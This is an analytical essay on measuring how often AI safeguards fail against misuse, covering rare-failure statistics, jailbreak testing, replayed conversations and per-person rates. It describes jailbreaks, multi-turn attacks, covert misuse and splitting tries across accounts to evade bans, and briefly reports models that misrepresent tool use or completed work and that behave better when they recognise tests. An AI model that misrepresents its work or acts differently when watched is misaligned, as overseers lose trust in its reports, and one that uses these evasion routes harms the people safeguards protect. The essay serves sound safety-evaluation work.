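On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws in line with the number being found. Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had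 seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Victims can take weeks to discover and report an attack, which may explain why the assessment changed so late.

The NCSC gave no numbers for the rise in AI-driven attacks. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Developers' counts of banned users would miss everybody who uses an open model. The agency also said that these tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so part of the rise could come from defenders noticing a larger share of attacks.

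In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts the reports it received from businesses about leaks of personal data through unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
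| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. For comparison, businesses reported 1,256 incidents in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

The regulator's document doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools but doesn't say how many. The number of reports could also be much higher than the number of attacks, because a business and its contractor may both report the same one. One of the break-ins that Anthropic described, at a software company, exposed the data of roughly 200 of the company's customers, each of which might file a report under a system like Japan's.

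A fivefold increase in successful attacks could mean five times as many attackers, or the same attackers working five times as fast. It could also mean that the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes and the chance of success all rose by 71%, since 1.71³ is about 5. The NCSC says the new tools are fast, thorough and cheap to run, which would let each attacker make more attacks and probably attract newcomers. There is therefore strong evidence that the amount of hacking isn't fixed, but weaker evidence that the number of hackers has changed.

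It would be risky to assume that the rates for other harms stay the same from one year to the next. At the ChatGPT rate of summer 2025, about 510 of 1.2 billion users would be detected asking over a similar period. If the share of users who ask also rose fivefold, that number would be nearly 2,600.

### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful missing data is the full distribution of tries per account among users flagged for serious misuse, not just the average. Suppose a company flags 1,000 people who made 20,000 tries in total. If each made 20, banning any ten would prevent 1% of the tries. If 990 people made ten each and the other ten made 1,010 each, banning those ten would prevent just over half.

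To measure how often people persist after a refusal, an AI company would need to group accounts that belong to the same person or organisation, and to separate a reseller's customers from one another. It would also have to allow for its own bans, which can make users seem less persistent than they are by stopping them before they try again. Suppose 1,000 people get a first refusal. The company bans 400 of them at once, 450 of the rest give up, and 150 try again. That is 15% of the whole group, but 25% of the 600 who had the chance. The 25% figure is the better estimate of persistence, provided that the company didn't ban the most determined people first.

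The share of attempts that succeeded, broken down by how many attempts the person had already made, would indicate whether persistent users are also more skilled. The share of banned people who return, and how soon they do, would help measure what a ban achieves. In one biological case, the operator of a platform for researchers regained access within days.

A company could also estimate how many misusers it misses by searching in two independent ways. If filters find 300 people, a separate review finds 50, and ten appear in both groups, then the filters caught a fifth of those the review found, which suggests a total of about 1,500 misusers. The true number would be higher if people who evade one method tend to evade the other.

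Anthropic gives message totals for some of its cases but no distribution of attempts per account, and no other developer appears to publish one. Companies have a reason to be careful, since attackers could use detailed figures to work out how many requests they can make before a ban. Companies could avoid most of that problem by publishing the distribution some months later and in broad bands, such as 1, 2 to 10, 11 to 100 and more than 100 attempts.

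## Measuring failures too rare to appear in tests

Even if companies published how many harmful requests people make, estimating how many succeed would still require knowing the chance that a request gets past the safeguards. A developer has to estimate this chance before release, using far fewer requests than the deployed system will receive. If the chance is one in a million, ten thousand tests will almost certainly produce no failures, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give that result.

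### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n independent samples, each with the same chance p of a failure, and sees no failures. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a rate counts as implausible if it would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the solution is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n samples without a failure, failure rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95% confidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug researchers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

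| Samples without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Weekly failures at that rate, 18 billion messages | Weekly failures at that rate, 18,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 54 million | 54 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 540,000 | 0.54 |

The weekly figure that applies depends on what the tester sampled. A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate per message if the tester sampled ordinary messages, or per try if the tester sampled harmful requests. The figure of 18,000 tries assumes, as in the earlier illustration, that one message in a million is a try.

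All these figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a week, a developer needs three samples without a failure for every message or try in that week, which means 54,000 harmful requests or 54 billion ordinary messages.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this reasoning to public safety tests. One widely used set has 520 harmful prompts, so a model that refuses them all could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would refuse all 520 in 95% of test runs.

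Kaur also calculated how much more likely a model is to pass all 520 prompts than one that fails twice as often. It is about 14 times as likely if the two models fail on 0.5% and 1% of prompts, but only 1.3 times as likely if they fail on 0.05% and 0.1%. Passing all 520 is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

The limit of 3/n can be too low. Test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 versions of each prompt and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's approximate correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 153 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.57% to about 2%. The limit is also too low if an automated judge misses harmful answers. If the judge recognises only half of them, the limit on the true rate doubles to 6/n.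 *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes a similar problem in medicine, and advises researchers who read that a trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A pass-or-fail test result gives little information, because a refusal counts as a pass whether the model had one chance in a hundred of answering or one in a trillion. Jones and colleagues use these differences in probability to forecast failures too rare to appear in their tests.

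Testers estimate each test query's elicitation probability (its chance of getting a harmful answer) and then look only at the highest values. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest value is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches. Someone who sends 100,000 queries should expect the highest value to reach a level that only one query in 100,000 reaches, and testers have to extrapolate from their smaller set to estimate that level.

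To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each chance p into a score that rises with p:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, allows three patterns for the highest values in a large sample. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score s falls in a straight line as s rises:

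ln(share above s) = as + b

Here a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that the best of n queries should reach:

s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, but the equation for the line requires a plus.) The paper fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to the number of queries expected after release, and converts the result back into a chance with p = e^(−e^(−s)).

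On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In the following example with invented numbers, the factor is 5/6.

| Number of queries | Highest chance among them | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 1 in 47 | Forecast |

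Small measurement errors grow in the forecast. If the tester had measured 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 for the best of 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 760, about four times as high. Fitting the forecast to ten scores instead of two makes it steadier, but it still depends on which queries happened to be in the test.

The line gives three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest chance of a harmful answer among n queries. In the example, it is 1 in 3,000 for 100,000 queries. This measure matters most when a user finds an effective wording and repeats it, since about 2,000 repeats would give an even chance of success. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 1 in 3,000, that share is 1 in 100,000. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer, and it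 suits cases where many people each ask once.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on their AI-written queries about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% of forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten.

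The average error across all those combinations was about fiftyfold, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even if the 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten had all been wrong by the full factor of ten, the rest would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the chances were so small that these errors seldom changed the forecast by more than a percentage point or two, but the errors matter in a deployment, where a small chance per query is multiplied by the number of queries.

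For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating risk is a worse mistake than overestimating it. The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. That curve depends mostly on typical queries, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about sixfold with the Gumbel line and more than a thousandfold with the log-normal curve.

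Most of the tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence to save computation, although a model could convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing a keyword that indicated the harmful information. In that test, the method predicted correctly in 75% of cases whether the highest chance would exceed 50%.

Three other limits matter more for misuse. The simulated attackers did not adapt to refusals. The test queries and the simulated deployment queries came from the same generator, whereas real misusers may ask in ways that no tester thought of. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, so nobody has checked whether the line stays straight out to a billion queries. The models were also versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced, and the line has to be fitted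 again for each new model.

### Making each sample count for more

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 by counting failures directly, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about ten million samples.

Researchers were able to measure rare failures on school mathematics problems with fewer samples because the failures clustered. On one type of problem, 82% of one model's mistakes occurred when a particular fraction appeared. A tester can sample such problems more often than they would normally occur, then give each failure less weight to compensate. In the best case, this cut the number of samples by a factor of 156. Misuse is harder to search this way because nobody can list every possible harmful request, as they can the possible numbers in a mathematics problem.

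*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to a model's answers. The method samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If 20% of the copy's answers are harmful and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and it estimates the chance of any answer that a judge would call harmful, not just one exact sentence. It requires access to the model's weights, and the judge can be wrong.

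The same experiments showed that the risk measured for one query can be a poor guide to the risk of a reworded version. Angell and colleagues had an AI system reword harmful queries without trying to evade the safeguards. For one query and model, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. A developer that had measured only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from that rewording by a factor of about 300 million.

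*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a rare event by breaking it into more likely steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly bad answer, one in ten of those produces a worse one, and so on, four steps reach an event with a chance of one in 10,000. Each step needs only enough samples to estimate a chance of one in ten. The method worked with as few as 200 samples in total and without access to the model's weights. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the tests covered overlong and repetitive answers. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates that users would encounter.

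Skilled testers can also get more evidence from a test than a fixed list of prompts provides. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a system fails on one prompt in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But a hundred related tries by the team count as one test, and someone must first measure the team's 90% success rate on a system already known to be unsafe. Kaur found that developers almost never report that rate.

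### Replaying old conversations with a new model

None of these methods measures how often the test queries would come up in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem by testing a new model on what people recently asked an older one.

OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counts how many of the new answers show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools or helping with violent crime. After release, the same grader checks real conversations so OpenAI can compare its predicted rates with the actual ones. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

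Replayed conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, which would make the measured failure rate too low. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 answers, that would mean predicting 15 or 6.7. OpenAI reports that the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. In this case, the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted this behavior in 1.7 per 100,000 answers,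 but it occurred in 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the live system, which OpenAI can try to fix.

Predictions for categories closer to misuse were mixed. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would help with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 answers per 100,000, and the rate after release was also 15.9. For extremism they predicted 1.3 and found 4.6. They had about 200,000 conversations to replay, so the predicted rate of 1.3 per 100,000 rested on two or three answers.

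Overall, the simulation predicted the new model's behavior about as well as assuming no change from the previous model. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where a forecast is most useful, beating the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI fixed these predictions after GPT-5.4 was public but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

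### The detection floor

A test's detection floor is the lowest failure rate it can reliably find. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 18 billion messages a week, a behaviour at that floor would occur 90,000 times a week.

Even this floor is too low if "reliably" means 95% of the time. About 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 were available for predicting GPT-5.4, and a behaviour with a rate of one in 200,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample that size. By the rule of three, the rate has to be at least one in 67,000 for the behaviour to have a 95% chance of appearing.

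| True rate | Average number in 200,000 conversations | Chance that it appears at all | Occurrences in 18 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 9 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 900,000 |
| 1 in 67,000 | 3 | 95% | 270,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 63% | 90,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 2% | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 18 |

Seeing a failure is also much easier than measuring its rate. A hundred occurrences are enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, and ten are enough to estimate it to within about a factor of two, before adding any error from the simulation itself. A single occurrence in 200,000 conversations is consistent with a rate anywhere from about one in 36,000 to one in eight million. A sample of 200,000 can therefore measure rates down to about one in 20,000 and will usually reveal somewhat rarer failures.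 Rates much lower than one in 200,000 must be extrapolated, using the Gumbel line or a similar method, and the extrapolation is only as reliable as the assumption that unseen queries follow the pattern of the seen ones.

New kinds of failure are harder to find than those the grader already checks for. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour and found none. They assumed they would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds at once, they could rule out only rates above about one in 35,000, which is roughly 500,000 messages a week.

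More computing power lowers the smallest failure rate that replaying conversations can detect, but slowly. A 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would require replaying 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then adjusting the estimate for the oversampling, as Kim and colleagues did with mathematics problems. OpenAI still considers adversarial testing necessary for rare and severe failures.

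### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from private data.

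The old conversations predicted failure rates surprisingly well. Although the real rates ranged over four powers of ten, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outsider to tell a common failure from a rare one, but often not to tell which of two similar models is safer. Predictions from WildChat identified the better model 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

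Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with AI agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and involve little use of tools, so they are a poor guide to how models behave when working on their own for hours. The rule of three also still limits detection. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behaviour needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples.

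### Why determined users may be missing

For misuse, who took part in the replayed conversations is a bigger problem than how many conversations were replayed. If one message in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, a random sample of 200,000 messages contains 0.2 attempts on average, and 82% of such samples contain none. If a simulation using one of those samples produced no failures, that would mean only that nobody in the sample had tried. Answers in the violent-wrongdoing category are much more common than one in a million, but the category is broad, and the people who received those answers may not have intended harm.

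People with something to hide are also more likely to be missing from the sample. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests made through the programming interface. A careful misuser might well choose a temporary chat, and anyone who automates requests would probably use the programming interface. Such people are even less likely to be among volunteers who agreed to publish their conversations.

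Replaying a single answer also misses how users persist after a refusal. Users wrote the recorded requests in response to the old model's refusals, and a determined user would have answered different refusals with different requests. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve its estimates, but those estimates are averages over ordinary traffic, which a few persistent misusers would barely affect. Old conversations also cannot contain a bypass that somebody discovers after release.

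A company could estimate the failure rate for misuse more closely by replaying only the tries that its monitoring has flagged. If it replayed 18,000 flagged tries and saw no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about one in 6,000 with 95% confidence, or three expected failures in the next 18,000 similar tries. This limit is far more useful than one from a random sample, but it covers only misusers who resemble those already caught.

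Outside researchers can't do even that, because no large public collection of real attacks exists, as far as Kaur knows. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the existing tests. Finding no failures on one kind of request doesn't show how low the failure rate is for another, however many requests of the first kind the tester adds.

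## Safety rates per query, per conversation and per person

A developer can divide its count of safeguard failures by different totals. In the same week of use, safeguards might fail in 0.002% of all replies, on 1% of harmful requests, and at least once for 87% of the people who set out to cause harm. All three rates can be correct, so readers need to know the unit to interpret any of them.

### What each unit measures

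| Unit | What to count | What to divide by | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | Harmful replies | Replies to all users | Whether a new model makes the service as a whole worse |
| Harmful requests | Harmful requests that get past the safeguards | All harmful requests | Whether refusal training or a filter has improved |
| Conversations | Conversations with at least one harmful reply | Conversations in which the user seeks harmful help | Whether safeguards hold up when a user rephrases and follows up |
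| People | Determined users who succeed at least once in a given period | All determined users | Whether to release a dangerous capability, and how much to spend on bans and identity checks |
| Effort | Hours, tries or money spent | Successful bypasses | Which attackers will give up, and how fast the developer must fix a bypass |

A rate per person needs a time period because someone who fails this week may succeed next month. The effort needed to succeed is easiest to report as a median, because some testers never succeed and an average over the successful ones would leave them out.

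### One deployment in all five units

Suppose a million ordinary users send ten harmless requests each, and 100 determined users make 200 harmful tries each, divided into ten conversations of 20. Each harmful try has an independent 1% chance of success. The system sends 10,020,000 replies, and on average 200 of them are harmful.

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 200 of 10,020,000 are harmful | 99.998% safe |
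| Harmful requests | 200 of 20,000 succeed | 99% refused |
| Conversations | 1 − 0.99²⁰ | 18% of harmful conversations include a success |
| People | 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ | 87% of determined users succeed at least once |
| Effort | 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ ½ | A median of 69 tries, or 69 minutes at one a minute |

These rates react to different changes, as the next table shows.

| Change to the deployment | Replies that are safe | Harmful requests refused | Determined users who succeed |
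|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.998% | 99% | 87% |
| Twice as many ordinary users | 99.999% | 99% | 87% |
| 20,000 curious people make one hopeless try each | 99.998% | 99.5% | 87% |
| Half the chance of success per try | 99.999% | 99.5% | 63% |
| Bans stop each determined user after 20 tries | 99.9998% | 99% | 18% |

Doubling the number of ordinary users improves the rate per reply as much as halving the chance of success does, but it protects nobody. Similarly, a surge of attempts that have no chance of succeeding raises the refusal rate without making anyone safer. Bans cut the share of determined users who succeed from 87% to 18% but leave the refusal rate at 99%, so a company that judged its bans by the refusal rate would conclude that they had achieved nothing.

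The 87% figure is probably too high for a real system that refuses 99% of tries, because some users and some goals have a much lower chance of success than others. If ten of the 100 determined users had all the successes, the system would still refuse 99% of tries, but only 10% of those users would succeed.

Converting a refusal rate into a rate per person requires knowing how many tries each person makes. Suppose 1% of 20,000 tries succeed. If 20,000 people made one try each, 1% of them would succeed. If 99 people made one try each and one other person automated the remaining 19,901, about two of the 100 would succeed, the person who automated and about one of the others.

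A rate per person also depends on how many answers the person needs. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it worries less about one biological answer getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated help tailored to each step. In the example, 87% of determined users get at least one answer, but only about 5% get five or more. For harms that require five answers, 5% is the better figure, unless the first success gives the user a bypass that works for the rest.

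### The same behaviour in different units

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) covers people in distress rather than misuse, but it gives rates per user and per message. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs. Gizmodo converted these rates to about 1.2 million people and nine million messages a week.

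A simple identity connects the two rates:

share of users = share of messages × (messages per user ÷ affected messages per affected user)

If we ignore the difference in definitions, each affected user sent about 7.5 affected messages. The average user sent about 22.5 messages in total, three times as many, so the share of users affected is three times the share of messages affected. For misuse, the share of messages could easily be larger than the share of users. In the invented deployment, determined users are 0.01% of all users but send 0.2% of the requests.

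Two problems can also look equally common when counted per user but not per message. OpenAI estimated that signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.15% of weekly users, the same share as for suicidal planning or intent, but in only 0.03% of messages.

The choice of a week also matters. Over a year, the share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, but nearly 8% if different people did so each week and the set of users stayed the same.

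### Single prompts and conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by researchers at the technology company Cisco, compared the failure rates of 15 models on single prompts and in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of attacks in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had one of the four highest failure rates on single prompts, at 34.05%, but the lowest in conversations, at 7.89%.

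Conley and Chang's 24.68% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. The attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 25% of conversations if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, and in about 74% if the attacks were independent. Treating 24.68% as the rate per conversation could therefore underestimate that rate by a factor of three.

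The change of unit may not explain the whole ninefold gap for GPT-5.4. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts but only about 97 conversations, so the two tests can't have covered exactly the same material. The results are good evidence that a ranking by single prompts can mislead. They don't estimate how often either kind of attack succeeds in real use, because the researchers picked many of the prompts for being hard to resist and tested the models without the filters a finished product would have. Cisco, which sells software for protecting AI systems, concludes that companies need defences outside the model. That conclusion is reasonable, but the tests didn't measure how well such defences work.

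### Which requests go into the denominator

Two safety rates in the same unit can still differ greatly if the tests use different requests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on severe biological requests, without its outer safeguards, and found 94.3% of its answers safe. In another test of severe biological requests, made up of attacks that AI systems had written specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, Sol refused only 10.3%. A low rate was expected on that test because of how the attacks were made. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests. Both results are needed to compare the models, because the first alone makes Astra look like a modest improvement and the second alone makes Sol look almost defenceless.

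The same problem affects rates of wrongly blocked requests, which measure how much safeguards hinder honest users. When the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 block an answer, an older model's reply replaces it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting that more than 95% of sessions had no such replacements. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, one independent tester saw replacements on roughly 8% of tasks, and another reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

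These figures are compatible because most people rarely ask about biology or hacking, so a filter can block nearly everything on those subjects and still affect few sessions. A biologist deciding whether to pay for the model needs to know how often the filter blocks biology questions, while Anthropic needs the rate per session to estimate how many customers its filters will annoy.

### Harmful projects made of harmless queries

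So far, we have assumed that someone can recognise a harmful request by reading it. In January 2025, an attacker blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. One person died and the explosion injured seven. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker had earlier asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

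A hobby shooter or a crime writer could ask any of these questions. A count of harmful requests would probably include none of them, so this attack would not lower a developer's refusal rate. The questions were dangerous because of the plan that connected them, which the attacker may never have described to the chatbot. A unit that covers the whole misuse project would at least include the attack.

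In its assessment of hacking risks for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recognises that a user can combine individually allowed steps into something harmful, and can spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. It therefore assesses this risk "at the operation and campaign level".

Brown and colleagues found that monitoring each user's requests over time was more promising than judging every request separately.

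The invented deployment shows why this can work. Suppose a filter flags 10% of harmful tries and 0.1% of ordinary requests. It raises about 2,000 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so five out of six are false. But a determined user sets off an average of 20 alarms, while an ordinary user rarely sets off any. If false alarms are spread at random and the company reviews only people with three or more, it will find practically all the determined users and probably no ordinary ones. This works without a more accurate filter because the company combines weak evidence from each determined user's 200 tries.

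OpenAI has started to do something similar for conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to about 15%.

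In May, the company wrote that it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. By September, it had given its monitoring systems more context about users it considered a high risk for hacking, and could make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of their requests.

### What developers report

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, already use several of these units. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model responds safely to difficult requests and how often it withstands every one of n attacks. The second figure is one minus the attacker's success rate within n tries. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports separately on single harmful requests, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, and longer conversations.

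OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also gives a rate for all replies. By replaying old conversations, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. At 18 billion replies a week, that would be about 1.5 million violating replies. The forecast covers what the model writes before any outer safeguard acts, so users could receive fewer. A per-reply rate is well suited to comparing a model with its predecessor. OpenAI used it to forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged the increase acceptable.

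Cards give some information about how much effort a jailbreak takes. For GPT-5.6, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. Real attackers can't, so equally skilled ones would probably have needed longer. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

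OpenAI also reports that it used more than 700,000 chip-hours of computing to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and an estimated 200,000 in one part of its testing of GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure the company's effort, but not how much computing an attacker would need, because OpenAI doesn't say how much each discovery took.

Rates per person are the least documented. The GPT-6 Astra card says that OpenAI may review accounts that repeatedly seek prohibited help, and may then restrict or ban them. But its enforcement section doesn't give the number of accounts that reached this stage, or how many had already received a harmful answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bans prevent most successes, as in the last row of the table above, or come too late to prevent many.

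### What the UK principles ask for

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers they are meant to stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit what the system will do, those that limit who can use it, and those that keep both working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, partly through outside testers.
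4. Plan regular reassessments, since people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The steps don't prescribe a unit, but the first one narrows the choice. The institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. This concerns what a user can achieve, so a developer can't show that it has met the requirement by reporting the share of single requests the model refuses. The success rate within many tries, or the number of hours a tester of known skill needs to succeed, would be better evidence. The second step also covers limits on access, such as bans and identity checks, and a refusal rate doesn't measure their effect.

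*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report results on shared tests, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they have. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

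A model's average rate can hide large differences between groups of users. In a test of creating working demonstrations of software flaws, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests with standard access and 92% with the less restricted access given to approved security professionals. This difference is intentional, and an average of the two figures would describe neither group. Rates can also depend on a model's settings. In Cisco's test, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%.

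GovAI's report also notes that evaluations mostly test the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how developers could combine results for all three into a "safeguard level" for each kind of attacker. That would be closer to a rate per person than anything in current system cards, though someone would still have to decide how to weight each part.

### Obstacles to a rate per person

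A company sees accounts rather than people. Suppose each determined user in the example divides the 200 tries among 20 accounts. There are then 2,000 malicious accounts making ten tries each, and about 10% of the accounts get a harmful answer. The company could truthfully report that 90% of malicious accounts never succeeded, although 87% of the people behind them got a harmful answer. Its rule of reviewing anyone with three alarms would also be much less effective, because only about 7% of these accounts would reach three.

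The opposite error occurs when one account serves many people, as with businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each of their users, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest. This works only if the business supplies the identifier and knows who its users are.

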